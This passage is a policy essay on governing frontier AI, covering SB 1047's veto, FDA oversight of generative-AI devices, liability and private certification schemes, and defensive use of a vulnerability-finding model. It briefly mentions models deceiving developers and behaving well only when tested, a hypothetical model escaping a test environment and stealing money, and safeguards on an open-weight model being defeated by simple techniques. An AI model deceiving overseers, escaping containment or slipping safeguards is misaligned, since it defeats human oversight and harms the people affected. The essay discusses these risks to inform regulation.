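Regulating uses also does not help with a fault that forms during training and is present wherever the model is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users have little ability to notice that a model is deceiving them, and may be harmed by the deception. They cite early experiments suggesting that a model might deceive its developers to avoid losing its original goals, though researchers dispute how well these experiments predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A hospital could find ordinary errors in a triage tool by checking it against past patients, but could not easily find out that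 the underlying model behaves well only when someone is testing it.

Wang and colleagues' answer is to allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules on activities and their consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

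Wang and colleagues think that catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control over advanced systems, can justify acting before a model's release. They are therefore close to Anderljung and colleagues on the most severe dangers, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues want evidence that supports plausible risks, but this condition is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, catastrophes often have little or no historical data. A regulator who waited for a clear demonstration of the risk might act too late.

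Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model, but they see this as a reason to regulate the companies that build those systems.

### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a version of the context argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the most prominent American proposal for regulating frontier models. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing these models and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if their failure to do so caused one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom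 vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have needed to be able to shut down the models they directly controlled.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

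The complaint about high-risk environments supports use-based regulation, but the point about small models does not. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, lawmakers need a better way to choose which models to cover, because a small model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whoever uses it. The complaint about basic functions is weaker than it sounds, because the bill's main duties concerned catastrophic harm and did not set separate rules for each thing a model does.

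Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and said that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. As an alternative, he pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days, each dealing with specific, known risks. The experts he enlisted at the time of the veto later wrote the 2025 California report.

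### Existing regulators instead of a new one

The White House took a related position in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), which recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. The framework would rely instead on industry-led standards and on existing regulators with expertise in their fields. A new agency would have to learn each of those fields from the beginning.

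But the White House would also give national security agencies a role alongside sector regulators. It asks Congress to ensure that these agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for potential dangers, including by consulting developers. The government would therefore still examine the models themselves. The recommendations do not include a requirement that developers cooperate.

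They would also bar states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model. States could enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, but could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. That last limit would also restrict some use-based rules, so the White House position is better described as a preference for existing law than as support for regulating uses more heavily.

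EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called the recommendations vague and noted that they do not change any law on their own. A draft bill that circulated in Congress a few months later focuses instead on the developers of powerful frontier models and leaves most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

### What a medical regulator can learn

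How well a sector-led system works depends on whether existing regulators can cope with general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a good test because its powers are unusually strong. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, the software company will generally need the FDA's permission to sell it, unless the risk is low. The FDA can also inspect the company, make it report deaths and serious injuries, and order a recall. These powers apply to the company that makes the device, not to the upstream developer, which has only supplied a component.

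In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to regulate devices built on models that generate text or images. The FDA took some inspiration from how physicians train and qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic. Its maker would then confirm in clinical conditions that it works as intended. Monitoring after sale would be stricter for riskier devices.

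An FDA advisory committee has also listed evidence that a device maker should provide, including how often the device makes errors or invents information, how serious the errors are, whether its results are consistent, and how it performs in different populations and settings. This evidence would avoid the framing trap because it concerns the finished tool and its intended patients. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would have to evaluate the device, not the foundation model underneath.

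But the committee warned that the device maker could have difficulty supplying all the evidence when another company owns the model, and suggested that information about the model's training data might then be important. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the underlying model can determine which requests a device refuses and which model version it runs on, while the device maker may have limited access to the details.

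The upstream developer can also change the model. Suppose the developer, worried about chemical weapons, makes the model more cautious about poisons. The triage tool might then refuse to rank a patient who has swallowed pesticide, even though the software company has not changed its own code. The company might not find out until a nurse reports the refusal.

The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for managing changes to a device, which range from documenting a change in the maker's own quality records to getting the FDA's authorisation first. The maker could also agree a plan with the FDA in advance for certain expected changes. These options help little if the maker does not know that the model has changed.

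One proposed remedy is a voluntary "master file". The upstream developer would give confidential information about its model directly to the FDA, which could consult it when reviewing devices built on that model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise any use of the model in a device, and that the device maker would stay responsible for its product.

Master files could solve the problem of trade secrets, but only if the upstream developer agrees to take part. A developer that wants health companies as customers has a reason to cooperate, but one that earns little from medicine may decide it isn't worth the trouble, and a small software company can do little to persuade it. The FDA could refuse to authorise a device without the information, but that would penalise the device maker. Legally requiring upstream developers to notify their customers of important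 changes would address the problem more directly.

This work is at an early stage. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market yet used generative AI for a function the FDA regulates. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments on its paper, with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the professional society RAPS. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

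Sector rules can also miss a general product that people use for a regulated purpose. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that when the committee discussed AI devices for mental health in November 2025, its chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Yet a person in distress may well turn to an ordinary chatbot for the same kind of help.

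### The job advertisement in Texas

Supporters of use-based regulation say it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that it can be more burdensome, because it covers far more people and activities. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill the Texas legislature seriously considered until mid-March 2025. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

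HB 1709 covered AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to services or opportunities, such as banking, health care or employment. The developers, distributors and business users of these systems would have had to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill's definition of a decision as including any smaller choice that could materially affect the final one.

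One example is a small company that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The algorithm has therefore arguably made a decision that affects access to employment, so the company might have to write an impact assessment for its use of social media. It might also have to write one if it used a language model to help draft the job description. To avoid these requirements, the company would have to rely on a court finding them absurd.

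The employer in this example would probably have been exempt, because by Ball and Ramakrishnan's own account the bill's duties on users applied only to companies that the federal Small Business Administration does not class as small. But on their reading, a large hospital might have to assess its job advertisements as well as its triage tool. It would also have to answer technical questions about AI systems that experts might struggle with. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some organisations to give up on AI as a result, and others to leave all decisions about it to senior managers. That would discourage ordinary staff from experimenting, which is often how new technologies spread.

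Wang and colleagues' approach suggests matching the scrutiny to the risk of each application. A law could cover software that ranks or rejects job applicants and leave out a tool that edits the job advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or health claims. Much of the trouble with HB 1709 therefore seems to come from its broad definition of a decision. Sector regulators are less likely to write rules that are too broad, since a medical regulator, for example, has no reason to cover job advertisements.

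Better drafting would not remove the whole burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators cannot foresee most uses of a general-purpose technology, and that rules about the right way to use it tend to write present habits into law. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model are expensive for the rest of society, while developers keep the profits from beneficial uses. They think developers should, morally, bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but they say that the law has no tool to make developers do so and that nobody yet understands well how to divide liability for misuse.

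## The case for relying on liability and private oversight

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, supporters of liability think the law can make developers bear the cost of harmful uses. They would let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay when those precautions fail. In theory, this requires less of the government than regulation does, because nobody has to work out in advance what a safe developer would do.

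Economists explain this with a simple model of accidents. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. Society wants the lowest total of:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Because it bears the cost of both the precautions and the harm, it has reason to choose the level of care that is best for society. The court only has to measure the harm. Courts more often apply negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than it should have. Negligence can produce the same level of care, but the court must work out what that level should have been.

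Negligence also gives a company reason to do too much of a risky activity, because the company pays nothing for accidents that happen despite proper care. Shavell (2008) describes this problem in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field. An AI developer might test each model properly and still release too many.

### Bad medical advice and a pandemic

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The answers vary a great deal between AI harms. They would differ, for example, between a man's death from a heart attack after a chatbot told him his chest pain could wait until Monday and a pandemic caused by a pathogen that an attacker used a model to create.

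Liability works well when companies know more than the government about the dangers they create. The chatbot's developer can find out how often its model gives such medical advice and what it would cost to improve it. In the pandemic case, the developer still knows the model best, but the government may know more about pathogens and about the people trying to make weapons, and may have to keep some of that information secret. The developer's knowledge is therefore a reason to rely on liability for the medical advice, but the comparison is mixed for the pandemic.

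The two cases differ most in whether the developer could pay. A large AI company can compensate a family for a death. A pandemic like COVID would cost trillions of dollars, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could spend $1 billion to halve the chance of a $5 trillion pandemic, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. This would reduce society's expected losses by $5 billion but the developer's by only $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit would not persuade the developer to spend the money.

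The man's family may find the conversation on his phone and sue. They would still have to show that he would probably have lived if he had gone to hospital. Many people harmed by bad advice will never connect the harm to the chatbot, but some will, and families have already sued chatbot companies over suicides. After a pandemic, investigators would have to trace the pathogen to the attacker and the attacker's work to a particular model. If that model was open-weight, there might be no record of its use.

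Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. But those costs arise only after harm, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, so liability looks cheaper when harm is rare. This saving hardly matters for pandemics, because testing a handful of frontier developers costs very little by comparison. It matters more for medical advice, since a regulator could not cheaply review everything a chatbot might tell a patient.

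Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should be the main way to control typical accidents, and that the government should directly restrict activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. The bad medical advice is closer to the first kind of risk, and the pandemic is clearly the second kind.

### When each tool helps the other

A government can also use both tools on the same risk. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, explain when this works better than negligence liability alone. In their model, a company does not know exactly how much care a court will demand, so it weighs the cost of more care against a lower chance of an accident and a lower chance that a court will find it careless.

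Extra spending on safety gives a company little legal protection if it has almost no idea what the court will require. A developer that thinks a court might demand anything from $5 million to $500 million of testing gains little by spending one more million, so it may test too little. If it is fairly sure that the court will demand about $20 million, spending $22 million makes it almost safe from a lawsuit, so it may test too much. A minimum safety rule helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on this argument, found that it needs one further, mild assumption.

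Frontier AI fits the first case, because courts have had little chance to say what a careful developer does. The article also finds that when liability and regulation work together, regulation should usually require less care than would be ideal, because the fear of lawsuits will push companies further. If lawsuits have no chance of succeeding, regulation has to require the ideal level of care. In the 1987 working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen suggest that lawsuits may have no chance when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear but people suspect it could be catastrophic.

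A modest rule could therefore be enough for a chatbot's medical advice but too weak for pandemics. The model also leaves out bankruptcy, another reason not to rely on lawsuits to make up for a weak rule on pandemics. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports combining liability with regulation, because money cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

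### Making developers pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that liability could do much more to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil thinks negligence suits advanced AI badly because a victim usually has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Nobody knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best available practice and still take a serious risk with other people's lives. Weil would have courts treat training and releasing such systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and apply strict liability. The developer would then have its own money at stake when deciding whether the risk was worth taking.

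Strict liability does not help when the harm is too large for the developer to pay. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, through punitive damages after a near miss, meaning an accident small enough to compensate but of a kind that could have been catastrophic. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that condition.

The idea extends a standard argument in economics. If a company pays for only half of the accidents it causes, doubling the damages restores its incentive to be careful. More generally, if the probability of having to pay is q and the harm is h, Shavell gives the right damages as (1/q)h.

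Suppose that a model escapes from a developer's test environment and steals $10 million online before the company shuts it down. The evidence shows that the developer should have expected a 1% chance of a contained accident like this and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $100 million. If the developer would pay only after the contained accident, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion for its expected payment to equal the catastrophe's expected cost.

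Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Otherwise a company with few assets could take enormous risks because it had little to lose. An insurer would have reason to inspect the developer and to charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to cover it.

Weil's plan has the advantage of making the developer pay after an event the developer can survive. But the $10 billion award depends entirely on the 0.01% estimate, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by much more than a factor of ten. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 1,000 times the compensation. The plan also gives developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so it would need reporting duties and whistleblower protection, which frontier regulation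 could supply.

Liability also works better for some catastrophes than for others. A model that pursues the wrong goals may well cause small accidents first, and the people harmed could sue. An attacker who is making a pathogen may give no warning, and if the police stop the plot in time, there may be no injured person who can sue.

Insurance gives a company the right incentives if the insurer can see how careful the company is, because the premium then rises and falls with the risk. If the insurer can't see this, full cover makes the company careless, so insurers usually sell only partial cover. Shavell adds that some American law forbids insurance against punitive damages, which would be a problem for a state that wanted both of Weil's proposals. Insurers would also need good dangerous-capability evaluations to set premiums, so compulsory insurance may depend on the same immature tests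 as licensing. No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so a policy would need a ceiling, and the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about harm above it.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, doubts that liability should govern frontier development. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that a developer should pay if its own model escapes and defrauds people. His doubts concern liability for misuse by customers. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball expects AI to become at least as basic to the economy as telephones.

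Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese AI agent Manus used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus harmed someone, the easiest target in an American court would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would then write the first safety standards, in whichever cases happened to come up. The damage could resemble that of the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and others unable to afford insurance or, sometimes, to get any.

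Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison with telephones therefore supports protecting developers that accept oversight more than it supports protecting all developers.

Ball's proposal offers that exchange. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to a yearly audit in return for a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue it in tort for harm caused by customers' misuse of its models. (A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone, such as negligence.) The developer would still have to obey civil rights law, consumer protection law and other statutes. It would lose the safe harbour if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

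In the medical example, the safe harbour would probably not apply, since a man who asks about his chest pain and believes the answer isn't misusing the chatbot. It would apply to the pandemic, where damages are a weak deterrent anyway. The safe harbour would weaken deterrence most for harms between these two in size. If criminals used a model to steal $50 million, the developer could easily pay the damages, and without the safe harbour, fear of a lawsuit might have led it to monitor its customers better. Ball suggests compromises, such as ending the full protection for incidents with more than $500 million in damage. That would restore some deterrence for large attacks but not for the $50 million theft.

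*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates a proposal for "regulatory markets" that Hadfield developed earlier with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and that influenced Ball. The government would decide what outcome it wants, for example that a model should not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. Licensed private regulators would work out the tests and procedures needed to achieve this, and compete for developers' business. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in better ways of testing and monitoring AI, which governments struggle to develop because most of the knowledge is inside AI companies.

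Unlike Ball's voluntary system, Hadfield's would require developers to hire a licensed regulator and remain in good standing, with penalties for those that did not. The nearest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA shows that a government can supervise a private regulator, but because it has a monopoly, it provides little evidence about whether competition between private regulators would work.

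Hadfield would combine these markets with two registers. The first, for frontier models, resembles the one that Toner and Fist discussed. Commercial customers' software might check a model's registration each time it used the model, so suspending the registration would quickly stop most sales. The second would cover AI agents, which can carry out a plan without constant supervision. An agent might order goods and sign contracts for days, leaving a supplier with an unpaid bill and no idea whom to sue. Registration would link the agent to a responsible person or company. If the law one day let people sue agents themselves, the agents would need their own assets or insurance. The register of agents would therefore make liability more useful by helping victims identify whom to sue and get paid.

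### Whether private overseers would be strict enough

A private regulator whose customers can leave has a reason to be lenient. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of any private body it finds negligent, and every developer that the body certified would then lose its legal protection. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier known for lax standards. Hadfield similarly argues that a private regulator that fails would lose all its business, and that its competitors would have reason to report it.

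A commission's threat to revoke a certifier's licence is least believable when the certifier has many large clients. Revoking the licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate. Having several certifiers of similar size would help, but there may be too few frontier developers to keep them all in business.

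Catastrophic risk is also hard to regulate by measuring outcomes. A government can compare private regulators of self-driving cars by counting their clients' crashes, but this wouldn't work for AI-assisted pandemics, because a private regulator with poor tests for biological weapons could have a perfect record for years. The government would have to judge the tests themselves. Hadfield plausibly thinks that supervising a few private regulators would be easier than supervising every AI company, but says that governments would still need technical expertise. In this case, they would need experts in biological weapons and AI.

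Ball and Hadfield both accept that industry might capture private regulators, as it sometimes does public ones. Ball suggests making the regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. Hadfield argues that private regulators would be harder to mislead because they would have more money for expertise, and that they are probably no more likely to be captured than a public agency. Neither has direct evidence from AI.

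Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general approach but worries that it could fail when the danger is greatest. A developer that believes its next model will transform the world may not care about later lawsuits, and so may not join a voluntary scheme. Only the government would have the authority to stop it. Yet if private bodies did most of the oversight, the government might not maintain the staff and knowledge it needed to intervene. Developers might also claim that their most advanced work was too sensitive for a private auditor to see.

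Leicht also points out that Ball's incentive works only while developers fear liability. If a legislature made the courts fairer and more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek certification. Hadfield's compulsory version avoids this problem and partly addresses the worry that a developer might refuse to join, but the government must be willing to enforce it.

### What compliance is worth in court

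Any law that combines safety rules with liability has to settle what happens when a developer follows the rules and someone is harmed anyway. Compliance could be a complete defence, count as evidence of reasonable care, or make no difference.

A complete defence gives developers certainty. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that the risk of mistakes by courts discourages companies from doing useful things. They conclude that compliance should sometimes block lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties. The drawback for AI is that fear of lawsuits would no longer push a protected developer to do more than the rules require, even if it discovered a danger that the rules overlook. A complete defence also conflicts with Kolstad and colleagues' advice to set the rule below the ideal level of care and rely on lawsuits to make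 up the difference.

If courts treat compliance only as evidence of care, developers still have reason to do more than the rules require. A strong version of this approach is a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. Ball mentions this as a weaker alternative to the safe harbour. It leaves developers less certain about their liability, and some might decide that certification wasn't worth the trouble. In 1987, Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence. According to Ball, many states later gave companies defences based on federal approval or compliance.

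If compliance makes no difference in court, developers will follow compulsory rules to avoid fines but have little reason to join a voluntary scheme. Compliance would naturally make no difference under Weil's strict liability, since a company that must pay regardless of how careful it was gains nothing by proving its care.

Whether following safety rules should protect a developer from lawsuits can depend on the harm. Passing a test for biological weapons doesn't show that a chatbot gives good advice on chest pain, so it should not help the developer defend a lawsuit over that advice. Even following rules on medical advice should probably count only as evidence of reasonable care, because lawsuits work fairly well there and the rules will miss many mistakes. Treating compliance as a complete defence is easier to justify for pandemics, where lawsuits do less to improve safety. But a developer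 with $100 billion would then no longer risk losing it in court, so the safety rules would have to be strict enough to make up for the lost deterrent.

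## The case for preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Safety rules, however strict, bind only the developers a government can reach. Other developers will eventually build models with the same abilities, and some will publish them. People who expect this see controls on frontier developers mainly as a way to gain time, and want to use it to make society harder to harm.

Helen Toner makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any older model costs less. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A government can therefore track how advanced AI has become by watching a few companies with enormous clusters, but to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away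 from criminals, it has to watch more people every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that even nuclear controls have required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They consider restrictions on access to AI brittle because these rely heavily on a single barrier, which fails everywhere once someone steals or publishes a model's weights. They prefer many separate defences, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends such resilience as the main approach to catastrophic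 risk.

### How quickly capabilities spread

The best measurements come from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open-weight models a set of hacking tasks and looks for the closed model that performed similarly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was about four months on short tasks that test individual skills, and almost seven on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI treats the figure for simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

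The US government's testing centre, CAISI, got similar results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched one from February 2026 at hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

The open models were also cheaper to run. By AISI's estimate, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

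AISI cautioned that these figures could not predict when open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It gave selected security partners access first and published the weights about two weeks later (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that use a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

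An ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release became available to anyone with suitable hardware in less than five months. AISI tested only hacking, and the gap could be longer or shorter in other fields, such as biology.

### The time that defenders can use

Toner calls the time between a clear warning of a capability and its spread an "adaptation buffer". Ideally, a leading developer discovers that its model can do something dangerous and tells the people responsible for defence, perhaps giving them early access to the model. They look for weaknesses and repair them before other developers match the capability. Eventually, one of those developers publishes a model that anyone can download.

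Bernardi and colleagues (2024) describe the defenders' work as a repeating cycle in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Society identifies and assesses the risks, considers possible responses, then carries out the suitable ones and measures whether they work. They call a society resilient if it can keep doing this well. Responses can include recovery as well as prevention. For example, a hospital can install security updates and also keep paper forms so that triage continues when its computers fail.

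Defenders cannot relax for the whole of the gap, because their work takes time. What is left over is the useful buffer:

useful buffer = time until the capability spreads − time that the defence needs

If the result is negative, attackers get the capability before the defence is ready.

Suppose a program many hospitals use for patient records has a serious flaw, and exploiting it takes a model as good as Mythos Preview. Selected defenders got that model on 7 April 2026, about 20 weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The two weeks the table shows for writing a fix is the average Anthropic reported for serious flaws, and the table's other figures are invented.

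| Step | Hospital that updates promptly | Hospital that waits for scheduled maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone scans the program and finds the flaw | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| People confirm the flaw and report it | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| The program's maintainers write a fix | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| The hospital tests and installs the fix | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time that the defence needs | 18 weeks | 25 weeks |
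| Useful buffer | 2 weeks | −5 weeks |

The first hospital finishes with two weeks to spare, while attackers have five weeks to break into the second. A better model for finding flaws would do little for the second hospital, since its main problem is its maintenance schedule. Without Z.ai's own two-week delay, the first hospital would have no margin.

A capability reaches different groups at different times. A criminal group might get it early by stealing a model or getting past the safeguards on a closed one. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who has not installed the fix.

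### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The release of Mythos Preview is the main real-world example of a developer deliberately creating such a buffer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release it to the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

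About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards. However, US export controls forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July. By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing into a system with three levels of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*.

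Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to run a fake bank website that looked completely genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

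Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers fixed them. By 22 May it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as it had rated them. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Six weeks was too early to expect most of the fixes, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

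Most reported flaws still had no known fix in the autumn. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%. In May the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or about 6%.

VulnCheck, a security company, gave a much bleaker account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), comparing just 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Most of the 37,966 were candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers. The 12% is therefore a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping, but it is still low.

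This is difficult partly because people have to check what the model finds. By October they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects can now ask for reports that nobody has checked, which moves the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from this service.

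Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster than volunteer maintainers, who have no comparable staff and have to coordinate with the people reporting each flaw. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security tool used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

The time available is also shrinking. In November Anthropic decided to give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for repairs that can't be finished that quickly, such as those to critical infrastructure.

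### How much difference early access made

Critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separating the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. The review combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months).

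Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

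If older models could already find many of these flaws, defenders could have started looking for them before April, and so could attackers. This weakens the case for waiting to prepare until a company announces a breakthrough. Restricting Mythos Preview probably delayed the exploitation of flaws more than their discovery.

Nobody knows how many attacks Glasswing prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributed to Anthropic. By early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack that anyone had publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, defenders may have repaired the important flaws in time, or investigators may not have traced attacks to the models behind them. Without a comparable group of software makers that lacked access, it is hard to tell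 which explanation is right. The repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made quietly to their own products may be the most valuable part of the project, but Cornelißen points out that outsiders cannot count them.

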